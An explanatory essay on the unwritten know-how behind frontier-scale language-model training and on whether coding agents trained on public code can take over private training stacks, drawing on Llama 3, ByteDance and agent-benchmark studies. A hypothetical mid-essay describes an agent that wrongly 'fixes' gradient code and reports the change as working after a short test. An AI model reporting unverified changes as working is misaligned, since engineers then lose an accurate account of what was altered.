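# Undocumented expertise in frontier-scale AI training as a barrier to automating it

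## What must someone know to run a frontier-scale training job?

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. At each training step, a computer runs a batch of text through the network and compares its prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one. The computer then calculates the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. These directions are called gradients, and the rule for applying them is called the optimiser.

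At frontier scale, companies train the largest models by repeating this step for months on tens of thousands of chips, or more, working in lockstep. The engineers in charge depend on a training stack, which is all the software that runs a training job, from the cluster scheduler to the training loop and the monitoring. Much of that software is private, and the engineers have never written down some of what they know. AI companies want to hand this work to agents, which are language models that use tools to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. How much they can hand over depends partly on what running a training job now requires of engineers.

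The best worked example is Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 GPUs (chips that do very many multiplications at once). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the job, and *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains why Meta arranged the chips as it did. Meta has since built systems for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, so the Llama 3 numbers are out of date, but the newer systems still have the same layers.

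### Chips, network and scheduler

The bottom layer is the chips and the wires between them. In the Llama 3 cluster, eight GPUs shared a server and a very fast internal link. Two servers filled a rack, 192 racks made a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods made the whole cluster. The training job used about two thirds of it. The network could carry every GPU's traffic at full speed within a pod, but had a seventh of that capacity between pods.

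These differences are greater in larger clusters. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's later network, which joins several buildings, a message between racks in the same zone takes 7 times as long as one within a rack. A message takes 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings.

GPUs exchange data through a communication library, which offers a few standard operations. In an all-reduce, the GPUs add up their numbers and every GPU receives the total. In an all-gather, each GPU contributes a piece and every GPU receives all the pieces. Nvidia supplies such a library with its chips, but Meta found it too slow at this scale and wrote its own version, NCCLX. Si and colleagues report that NCCLX cut the time of a training step by up to 12% and started a job on 96,000 GPUs up to 11 times faster.

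Whoever looks after this layer has to know which traffic can tolerate a slow path. Some of the other knowledge needed is about heat and power in the data centre. Meta's engineers noticed that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat slowed the GPUs. They also found that when tens of thousands of GPUs pause together, for instance to save their state, the data centre's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts.

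The scheduler decides which machines a job gets. Meta's scheduler uses the network's layout to limit traffic between pods. The operator must also know which machines are healthy, which isn't easy. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, point out that restarting a job after a failure can bring in degraded machines, which can then cause another failure. No company keeps enough spare machines to replace all those in a job of this size, so a person or a program has to find the bad ones. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keeps a few machines on standby that must pass a self-check before they join the job.

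### The parallelism scheme

A parallelism scheme is the way a model, its data and its computation are divided among many chips. Some division is unavoidable because a single chip has too little memory. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's open guide to training on GPU clusters, describes a common recipe in which each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for the optimiser's running averages. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs 6,480 GB. Each of Meta's GPUs had 80 GB, so this training state alone would fill 81 of them, leaving no room for the intermediate results (activations) that the calculation also needs.

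Engineers have five main ways to divide the work, and they combine them.

| Type | What it splits | What the chips must exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch of text: each copy of the model reads different examples | Gradients, combined across all copies; in Llama 3 also the updated parameters | Once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | The weight matrices inside each layer | Partial results of the layer's multiplications | Four times in every layer |
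| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers, into successive stages | Activations going forward, gradients coming back | At every boundary between stages |
| Context parallelism | Each long text sequence, into segments | The keys and values through which a token draws on earlier tokens | Once in every layer |
| Expert parallelism | The "experts", alternative sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's data, sent to the GPU that holds its expert and back | At every layer that has experts |

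The frequencies in the first four rows are Chu and colleagues' figures for Llama 3, which was not a mixture-of-experts model. How often the chips exchange data matters less than whether they have to wait for it. In data parallelism, gradients can travel while the GPUs are still calculating, but in tensor parallelism the next calculation needs the exchanged data, so every GPU in the group sits idle until it arrives. Training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) give a rule of thumb: data parallelism adds almost no overhead, tensor parallelism should stay inside one server, pipeline parallelism needs careful scheduling, and a newcomer should add them in that order.

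### A worked layout: 8 × 16 × 128

For most of its training, Llama 3 used tensor parallelism of 8, pipeline parallelism of 16 and data parallelism of 128.

To train Llama 3, Meta split each weight matrix across the eight GPUs in a server and divided the model's 126 layers among a pipeline of 16 servers, so one complete copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. Meta ran 128 copies in parallel, which gives the 16,384 GPUs listed in the configuration table of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Each step used 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 16 million tokens, so each copy received 16 sequences. At 2 bytes per parameter, each GPU held about 6.3 GB of the model's weights.

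The tensor factor of 8 follows from a short calculation. With a tensor factor of *t* and a pipeline factor of *p*, 16,384 GPUs hold 16,384/(*t* × *p*) copies of the model. Dividing 2,048 sequences among them gives each copy *t* × *p*/8 sequences. At the start of a step, the last pipeline stage is idle until the first sequence reaches it, and at the end the first stages are idle because they have no sequences left to process. To limit this idle time, Meta wanted at least as many sequences per copy as there were stages, so *t* × *p*/8 ≥ *p*, which means *t* ≥ 8. But a server has only eight GPUs, and a larger *t* would have made tensor parallelism use the slower network, so 8 was the only value left. Meta then chose 16 pipeline stages to make the model fit in memory.

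Suppose an engineer cuts the tensor factor from 8 to 4 and leaves the number of GPUs and pipeline stages alone. Each GPU now holds twice as much of the model, 12.7 GB of weights. The exchange inside each layer takes less time because it involves four GPUs instead of eight. But the number of model copies doubles to 256, so each copy gets only 8 sequences per step instead of 16. The ratio of idle to working time in a pipeline is (*p* − 1)/(*m* × *v*), where *p* is the number of stages (16 here), *m* the number of pieces of work per step, and *v* the number of chunks of layers on each GPU. Halving the sequences halves *m*, which doubles the ratio. Chu and colleagues measured idle time of 12% with 16 sequences per copy, so the new layout would have idle time of about 24%.

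Raising the tensor factor to 16 cuts the weights to 3.2 GB per GPU, but the exchange that happens four times in every layer now has to cross between servers. In Hugging Face's benchmarks, throughput typically fell by around 43% when tensor parallelism spread from one server to two, compared with 14% for pipeline parallelism.

An engineer can't reliably settle such questions on a small cluster and scale up the answer. In tests on about 2,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues saw a gain of roughly 10% from cutting the tensor factor from 8 to 4, a change that looks poor at 16,384 GPUs. They note that the benefit depends on the model, the hardware and the size of the cluster. Wan and colleagues report that, in ByteDance's experience, the layouts and optimisations chosen in small tests are often not the best at full size, and engineers have to keep tuning while the real job runs.

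Layout and model design also affect each other. Meta's engineers first planned 128 layers but removed one each from the first and last pipeline stages because those stages had extra work, leaving 126. Later, when Meta moved to sequences of 131,072 tokens, a batch of the same total length contained only 128 sequences, one per copy of the model, so the pipelines would have been mostly empty. The engineers introduced context parallelism of 16 and cut the data factor to 8, which kept the product at 16,384 (8 × 16 × 16 × 8).

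### Keeping the run going

All these GPUs advance together, so the failure of a single one can stop the job, and at this scale something fails every few hours. The checkpointing and recovery layer limits the damage by having each GPU periodically write its share of the model's state to storage, up to 4 GB per GPU for Llama 3. After a failure, the job reloads the last saved state and repeats the lost steps. Saving more often reduces the work repeated after a crash but takes more time during training. The operator must know how much data the storage system can absorb in one burst and how the saved pieces relate to the parallelism layout. If that layout has changed since the last checkpoint, the software has to split the state again, and ByteDance traced some of its stalled jobs to mistakes in configuring this step.

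Operators usually check a job's health by monitoring the loss (the model's average prediction error, which should fall), the speed of each step and the traffic between GPUs. A crash with an error message is easy to notice. But a job may also hang without any message, and with the standard communication library 30 or 60 minutes can pass before a timer reports it. One slow GPU can hold back thousands of others, and the delay often shows up first somewhere other than where it began. Chu and colleagues describe how to trace it to a single GPU by finding the slowest copy of the model, then the slowest stage within that copy, and so on inwards.

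The worst errors are silent ones, which produce wrong results without a crash or a warning. A faulty chip may occasionally miscalculate, and because the copies of the model pool their gradients, one corrupted value can spread to the whole model in a single step. ByteDance's engineers spent more than eight hours on stress tests to find the machines behind one such fault. Bugs in the code can also be silent. Computers round numbers, so adding the same gradients in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and a new layout changes the order. If the loss then drifts slightly from the expected curve, the cause may be harmless rounding or a real bug. Meta's engineers distinguished the two by making a simpler version of the program add its numbers in the same order as the parallel one. Any remaining difference, even in a single bit, meant there was a bug.

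Run management means watching a training run and deciding when to stop, restart, roll back or change it. Some changes are routine. During Llama 3's training, Meta raised the batch size twice, added more non-English text and mathematics, and reduced the share of data it had come to consider low-quality. Other decisions respond to sudden problems. When the loss jumps, the cause may be a bad batch of text, a bug in recently changed code or a failing chip. The team can skip the batch, adjust a setting, go back to an earlier checkpoint or wait to see if the loss recovers. Stopping Llama 3's cluster for an hour lost 16,384 GPU-hours, and wrongly continuing the run could have lost many more.

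### Three kinds of knowledge

What these operators know falls into three groups, and the difference between them matters for everything that follows.

Some of the necessary knowledge is public. For example, Hugging Face's guide includes the formula for idle time in a pipeline, alongside working code.

A second part is private written knowledge, the code, documents, chats and logs inside a lab that outsiders cannot see. Hugging Face calls the training code and the know-how around it "the most challenging part" of building large models and says much of it is in private codebases. Meta, for example, used an in-house program to spread the optimiser's data across GPUs. Some of this knowledge later becomes public. NCCLX was an internal library when Meta trained Llama 3, but by late 2025 Si and colleagues were linking to its code.

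The third part is undocumented expertise, which is what staff know and use but have not written down. Any published example will be imperfect, because publishing it documents it. The closest is perhaps a stalled job at ByteDance that took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. Wan and colleagues report the stall and its cause, but an experienced engineer's sense of which possible cause to check first, and which alarm to ignore, may not be recorded in any log. The engineers probably relied heavily on that sense in this case, though this is an inference.

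Philosophers and sociologists have long called knowledge of the third sort tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, introduced the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow. If run management is like that, asking engineers to write everything down will not capture it.

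The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how scientists pass on skills, thought the word "tacit" covered too much. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separated knowledge that people could put into words, but haven't, from knowledge that is hard to put into words. He called the first kind relational. It stays unwritten because nobody asked, nobody had time, the expert assumed everyone knew, or someone wanted to keep it secret. An engineer's knowledge that a certain row of machines becomes unreliable in hot weather would be relational, and could be written down in ten minutes. Collins divided the second kind in two. Some of it is bodily, such as balance on a bicycle, and has little bearing on work at a keyboard. The rest belongs to a group, and people learn it only by taking part in the group's life. A sense of when a fluctuation in the loss justifies stopping the run might be this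 last kind, or it might be relational knowledge that nobody has written down yet.

Some people argue that agents trained mostly on public code will struggle to take over frontier-scale training, because the software is private and much of the know-how is unwritten. Others answer that a lab can quickly remove this obstacle by giving its agents access to internal code and records, or by training them on these.

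## How much of this knowledge is already public?

Some of this knowledge is already in the public text that agents learn from, which weakens the claim that they will struggle without it. Anyone can download working code for all five types of parallelism, and ByteDance has published detailed accounts of what goes wrong on ten thousand GPUs. Much less is public about the software that the leading labs run today, the attempts that failed and the reasons behind particular settings.

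### Open frameworks

Methods for combining types of parallelism have been public since at least 2021. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, and reports running training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. Nvidia has kept developing the open code, and its core library is now called Megatron-Core.

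Public material explains trade-offs as well as code. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, as its main example. The model has 685 billion parameters but applies only 37 billion to each token, so the GPUs have little calculation to do while they wait for data. Without tuning, sending tokens to their experts and back can take up to 60% of training time. Nvidia recommends first finding the layouts that fit in memory, then choosing the best of those, and finally measuring the job and removing its bottlenecks. An agent could follow these steps, but Nvidia reports Megatron Core's use on clusters of up to thousands of GPUs, which is short of frontier scale.

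TorchTitan, an open-source library from Meta's PyTorch team, offers the main types of parallelism in a smaller codebase than Megatron-Core's. In February 2025 DeepSeek released several of the libraries behind its own models, including DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts in mixture-of-experts models. Megatron-Core now supports DeepEP, so software that was private to one lab became usable through a public library in about a year.

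*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a rare measurement of how much private work adds to public code. ByteDance's engineers heavily modified the public Megatron-LM code, then trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs with both versions. Their changes raised the share of the chips' theoretical capacity in use from 41.2% to 55.2%, which cut the time to train on 300 billion tokens from 2.37 days to 1.75.

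Private systems work accounts for only part of that gain. In a breakdown on 256 GPUs, the total improvement was 17.6 percentage points, and 8.6 of those came from changes to the model and the optimiser that other researchers had already published. The comparison also dates from 2023, and the public code has improved since. In that comparison, a team with only the public version would have needed about a third more time, which is very expensive at this scale but would not have prevented it from training the model.

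### What ByteDance wrote down

Work on speed is easier to publish than the troubleshooting behind a long run, which is closer to what people mean by expertise. Even so, MegaScale (Jiang et al.) contains a surprising amount of troubleshooting. It describes a run of several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs that restarted over 100 times. Software automatically found and fixed more than 90% of the faults, and engineers worked through the rest.

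One of these faults made training gradually slow down. The engineers saw that the calculations took no longer than before and that the network was stable. The delay was in the last exchange of gradients, which some GPUs started increasingly later than others as the run went on. The engineers eventually traced this to small irregularities in the code, such as garbage collection (pauses to free unused memory). Each pause was harmless in itself, but because the GPUs ran in lockstep, it delayed all of them.

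The engineers also found that about 0.5% of machines were substantially slower than the rest, even though these machines had passed a standard test of single GPUs. Starting a job on 2,048 GPUs took 1,047 seconds, mostly because of how the GPUs registered with each other. The engineers cut this to under 5 seconds by replacing one component and reordering the setup.

Wan and colleagues' later paper on ByteDance's recovery system adds counts and thresholds. Of the incidents ByteDance recorded in 778,135 jobs over three months, 36% were errors from CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming GPUs), 17% were deliberate restarts to change code or data, and 10% were hangs. The system allows a couple of network alerts within five minutes before it removes a machine, because some network faults repair themselves. It treats a fivefold jump in the loss as a sign of a fault. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600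 GPUs, removing a machine flagged by the live checks resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and reverting to older code resolved 9%.

Numbers like these, and some of the anecdotes, are a partial written substitute for an engineer's sense of what to check first. In one case, the GPUs slowed down because a diagnostic tool had removed a setting that locked their clock speed. Few people would guess that without having seen it or read about it.

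However, both papers tend to give lessons without the details needed to apply them. Jiang and colleagues name garbage collection as one cause but refer to the others only as certain PyTorch operations. They advise a longer network timeout without giving a value. Wan and colleagues' system depends on an internal scheduler and metadata store, so readers can learn its design but can't run it.

### Logbooks, playbooks and open projects

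The fullest public records come from smaller runs. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a model it trained on 992 GPUs. The engineers on duty recorded broken machines, jumps in the loss and what they tried next. BigScience, an international research collaboration, kept a similar public log for BLOOM, a model of about the same size trained on 384 GPUs. The hardware is long out of date, but the notes include wrong guesses and abandoned attempts, which papers usually omit.

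A more recent example is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes the development of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the team trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens, using 384 GPUs for 24 days.

*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) summarises a silent error in the run. After a trillion tokens, the model was performing worse than the team expected because all the GPUs in a tensor-parallel group had the same random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. Each GPU should have had its own. The team fixed this with one line of code that added each GPU's position in the group to the seed, but they had to start the whole run again. An agent can learn from this account to check the seeds.

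Some projects publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI releases the code, data, intermediate checkpoints and training logs of its OLMo models. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, posts its experiments as they happen, including those that don't work. Other accounts appeared in 2026. *From Detection to Recovery* covers operations on a cluster of 504 recent Nvidia GPUs and lists the hardware and software versions. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* describes the first complete language-model training effort of its size on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer. The parts of the system already worked well individually, but using them together under sustained load exposed problems that were hard to foresee.

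| Run | GPUs | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 384 | Code, settings and a running chronicle |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 384 | Code, data recipe and an account of the bugs |
| OPT-175B (2022) | 992 | Code and the engineers' logbook |
| ByteDance's 175-billion-parameter test (2024) | 12,288 | A paper with selected problems and fixes |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 | Papers on the design, and the finished model |

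In the table, the runs with the most candid records used hundreds of GPUs. For the runs that used more than ten thousand, the public has only what the company chose to publish in a paper. A model trained on all of this material would have seen many accounts of how training goes wrong, but mostly at a scale where many of the worst problems don't occur.

### What outsiders cannot read

Hugging Face's playbook criticizes published reports for showing only what worked, and the team that wrote it had many failures to describe. Lewis Tunstall, a member of that team, goes further in the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, writing that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. The team has some reason to stress how much others leave out, because its playbook is meant to reveal such secrets. But Jiang and colleagues made the same complaint in 2024,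 saying that technical reports mostly compared models' performance and omitted the infrastructure.

Frontier companies also disclose less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, the hardware and the training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders usually can't find out which parallelism scheme was used to train a current closed model, let alone why the engineers chose it or which others they tried first.

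Even a relatively open company leaves most of the steps between a first version and a good one out of what it publishes. Wan and colleagues report that in two production jobs on 9,600 GPUs, ByteDance's tuning during training made the code 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient as the naive initial version. The paper charts the gains and names the general types of change, but readers would have to rediscover the individual changes to reproduce the gains.

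Software for in-house chips is another gap in public knowledge. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, and publishes some of the software for them, including the programming library JAX. Marin's open code also runs on TPUs. But Google has not published the software it uses internally to tie thousands of TPUs into one machine, as a recent criminal case shows.

Outsiders can't fill all these gaps with their own experiments. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026), which proposes a way to imitate large jobs on a few chips, notes that engineers sometimes have to take over an entire production cluster to reproduce a failure that appears only at full size. Universities and volunteer groups don't have such clusters, so the public record of these failures depends entirely on what a few companies choose to release.

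### What one engineer thought was worth stealing

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists secrets about the design of Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. These are the bottom layers of the training stack, and the list includes no model or training recipe.

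In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan, the company Ding founded in China, claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The document was a sales pitch, so it is weak evidence that copying the platform would have been easy. It also offered experience alongside the files. The jury had to decide whether Ding stole trade secrets, not whether a team with only the files could have built a working cluster.

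The verdict supports the view that this knowledge was not public at the time, because US law protects a trade secret only if it isn't generally known. Ding's lawyers disputed this point. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that much of his defence was that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

Prosecutors described more than two thousand pages taken by Ding, which is perhaps a million words. We can't tell from the case whether this was a small part of what Google had written or whether the written knowledge about a very large training cluster is fairly compact.

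In August 2026 the judge threw out Ding's economic espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions stood, and in September he was sentenced to just under a year in prison. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Chinese start-up investor that denies having funded Zhisuan) and three linked firms. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

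### How know-how travels between labs

Most knowledge spreads without anyone committing a crime. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, describes how researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct other labs' advances from public information. It also suggests that merely showing something can be done encourages others to imitate it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed with their own within months.

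Large companies also adopt ideas from small open projects. MegaScale was faster partly because of a layer design that runs two parts of the calculation at the same time instead of one after the other. Jiang and colleagues credit the design to GPT-J, a small open model from 2021 with ties to the volunteer group EleutherAI. Google then used it in its much larger PaLM, and ByteDance cited Google's results as evidence that it was safe to adopt.

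These examples are mostly about model designs and training methods, though, and there is reason to expect cluster software to spread more slowly. A competitor can use a new model and guess how its makers trained it, but the model's answers contain almost no information about the scheduler, the network settings or how the engineers dealt with slow machines. Competitors have to learn those details from papers, released code or people who already know them.

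Epoch AI also doubts that copying is enough to close a large gap. It points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could learn everything important from others, they would need far fewer experiments. This is only indirect evidence about training expertise, because Epoch AI was asking whether labs with a tenth of the computing power can compete. But it suggests that labs still have much to work out even when they know what a rival did.

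This question is part of an older debate about AI companies' intangible assets: their software, skills and working habits, as opposed to their chips and money. If these assets are hard to reproduce, established labs have a lasting advantage over newcomers. People who doubt this advantage often cite Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. By their account, it built its infrastructure for training large models from scratch in less than a year.

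People who think the barrier is low conclude that the essential knowledge was small enough for a fairly small group to take from one company and turn into working software at another, without bringing the old codebase or spending a decade rebuilding it. If they are right, a capable learner with access to the right people and records might not need long either.

The same facts can also support the other side. Anthropic's founders had built such a system before, and how quickly they rebuilt one is weak evidence of how someone without that experience would do. An agent that has learned only from public text lacks that experience, because it has read the papers but never worked on a training cluster.

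EleutherAI is a better comparison for a newcomer. Its members had little money and little experience of such work, but they trained a 20-billion-parameter model and published it in 2022. This shows people could get quite far with public knowledge and persistence. However, Google's PaLM, from the same year, had 540 billion parameters, so EleutherAI's model was well short of the frontier even then.

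Both examples are also old. The largest runs now use many times more chips, and the work has probably split into more specialities, such as networking, low-level GPU code and failure recovery. Founders leaving a lab today might each know one speciality very well without knowing, between them, how to run the whole job. Hiring would then still be the fastest way to move the knowledge, but a new company would need to hire more people to get all of it.

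## Why might agents trained on public code fail on a lab's private software?

A new lab can hire people who have run a training job before. An agent starts with what it learned from its training data, most of it public, and some people expect this to be a serious handicap on private software. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models do best on code that resembles their training data.
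2. Labs' private training stacks differ from public code.
3. The code doesn't show all of these differences, or the reasons for them.
4. Mistakes at frontier scale are costly and often silent, so an agent can't just try things until they work.
5. Agents will therefore need help from people who know the stack.

Evidence could refute any of the four premises. The claim about resemblance would be wrong if agents did as well with unfamiliar software as with familiar software. The claim that private stacks differ would be wrong if they were mostly public libraries with different settings. The claim about hidden differences would be wrong if an agent given only a lab's repository made changes as good as an experienced engineer's. And if short, cheap tests caught nearly all serious mistakes, the cost of mistakes in a long run would matter much less.

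The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that only people can supply the knowledge the agent lacks. An agent that could get it from records, experiments or further training wouldn't need those people for long.

A lab's private software can contain a lot that looks familiar, as ByteDance's modified version of Megatron-LM does. Mistakes can still be silent and expensive, even in a fairly small training run, as SmolLM3's random-seed error was.

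### The pull of common practice

A language model writes code by predicting one token at a time, based on the text in its context, such as an open file, and on patterns from its training data. If thousands of public programs handle a situation in the same way, the model assigns that approach a high probability. A few lines showing that a lab's project does it differently may not outweigh the public pattern. That pattern probably has the most influence when the rest of the code looks ordinary, as much of a training stack does if engineers wrote it with PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks.

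Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, ran into this in 2025 while writing nanochat. The repository has about 8,000 lines and covers every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. He described the experience that October in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

Nanochat trains on eight GPUs, which have to combine their gradients. Most PyTorch programs do this with a standard component called Distributed Data Parallel, which starts exchanging gradients while the GPUs are still calculating them. Karpathy didn't need it and wrote his own routine inside the optimiser. The agents kept pushing him to use the standard component. They also used outdated functions and filled the code with error handling that he didn't want.

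The agents could read Karpathy's routine in the repository, but they gave too little weight to what they could read there. He told Patel that the models had "too much memory" of the usual ways of doing things. In a post that a Hacker News user quoted, he called the agents "net unhelpful" and suggested that "possibly the repo is too far off the data distribution", meaning too unlike their training data.

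This is one programmer's account, and some of his complaints were about style. He also found agents helpful in writing a routine report and in rewriting the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. The models had been trained on plenty of Rust code, and any mistake would show up quickly because he had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to compare the two.

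### Functions that don't exist

Agents can also get a private library's interface wrong. A model that has never seen the library may guess a function's name from similar libraries, or call a real function incorrectly. Researchers have found that reading the documentation often isn't enough to prevent these mistakes.

Outside researchers can't usually test models on companies' private code, so they look for public libraries that are too new for the models to know well. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two libraries first released in 2024, ndonnx for working with arrays of numbers and numba-cuda for programming Nvidia GPUs in Python. The researchers wrote 356 tasks, each with about nine tests, and compared how models did with no documentation and with a description of every function the task required.

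The descriptions raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate on a single attempt only from 30% to 39% with numba-cuda and from 27% to 38% with ndonnx. Zhang and colleagues examined the failures and found that the models mostly had the information they needed but didn't use it properly. In one case, a multiplication function needed at least one ndonnx array as input. This was in the description, but the model passed the function ordinary inputs and the program crashed.

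*Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks and found similar mistakes. One model called a function named "average", which other array libraries have but ndonnx doesn't. The model was probably copying those libraries. Another model used a sum where it needed a mean. The program ran without crashing, and only the test of its output revealed the error. In a training stack without such a test, the error would be silent.

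It can also help if private software resembles public code. Qwen3-32B solved 53% of the numba-cuda tasks without documentation, and adding documentation made almost no difference. Li and colleagues explain that many of these tasks contained strong hints of ordinary GPU programming, which the larger models already knew. On the ndonnx tasks, documentation raised the same model's score from 24% to 51%.

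An agent may therefore find most of a private stack built on public code easy to work with, but be misled by a few parts of it. For example, it would recognise most of a modified version of Megatron-LM, but might assume that a function an engineer had changed still behaved as it does in the public version. Neither study tested this directly.

The numbers are also a poor guide to what current agents can do, because DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024 and the models couldn't run and fix their code before answering. The two teams overlap and used the same tasks, so the second study doesn't independently confirm the first.

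### Code that looks wrong but isn't

An agent may find unexplained code that looks like a mistake. Suppose a lab trains 128 copies of a model in parallel. Public code usually averages the copies' gradients by adding them up and dividing by 128. This lab's code only adds them up, because each copy has already divided its loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch rather than in its own share. The engineer left no comment because the reason seemed obvious.

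An agent tidying this code might find a sum where public code nearly always has an average, and add a division that it wrongly assumes is missing. Every gradient would then be 128 times too small.

Training can look normal at first despite this mistake, because Adam, a very common optimiser, scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. A constant factor in the gradients therefore largely cancels out. In a short test the loss falls as before, and the agent reports that the change works.

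The change has disabled gradient clipping, a safeguard that shrinks the gradients whenever their total size in a step exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1, ordinary steps measure about 0.3, and a bad batch of text produces a gradient of 10. The old code would have shrunk that gradient to 1. Now the same batch's gradient measures only 0.08, far below the limit, so the code doesn't shrink it. Compared with an ordinary step, the bad batch enters the optimiser's calculations ten times as strongly as before. If the loss jumps three weeks later, the engineers will probably suspect the data or a faulty chip first.

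A new employee could make the same mistake, and a careful agent could avoid it. The reason for the missing division is in the code that calculates the loss, so an agent that read both files could work it out. A graph of gradient size would also show a 128-fold drop as soon as the change took effect. But if the lab had written the odd code because of a hardware fault or a failed run two years earlier, and nobody had recorded the reason, the agent would have to ask someone who remembered.

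Some evidence suggests that unwritten knowledge of this kind matters in ordinary software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced developers worked on repositories they had known for years, using AI tools for some tasks but not for others. The developers often said the tools lacked the undocumented knowledge of the code that they themselves relied on. METR listed this as one of several likely reasons tasks took 19% longer with AI.

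That result is now out of date. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and that 47 new developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because 30–50% of developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If the improvement is real, better tools either found more of the missing knowledge or saved enough time elsewhere to make up for it, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

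### What an agent can find out for itself

People who doubt this argument reply that an agent may still be able to learn what its training data lacks by reading the repository, running the code and observing the results. Recent experiments with rare programming languages support this reply more strongly than one might expect.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short programming problems in five languages invented as puzzles or jokes. In Brainfuck, for example, programs are built from eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. Even with documentation and up to five rounds of error messages, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the five rare languages. Adding three solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points.

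These results seem to confirm that models depend on familiar code, but unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap, because the languages are also hard by design and the models had very little opportunity to experiment. In an early test reported on the *EsoLang-Bench* website, agents could run their code, but the best score on Brainfuck was still only 13.8%.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested six agents on the same problems in four of the five languages. The agents could keep files from one problem to the next, run their code as often as they liked, and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

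The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. In one problem, Opus submitted a handwritten program that failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, and the result, which was 13 times longer, passed. When the researchers banned this method, performance fell sharply. The two papers together show how much GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck depended on what it could do:

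| What GPT-5.4 could use | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5% |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of error messages | 6.2% |
| An agent's workspace, writing Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| An agent's workspace, with Python to generate the Brainfuck | 98.8% |

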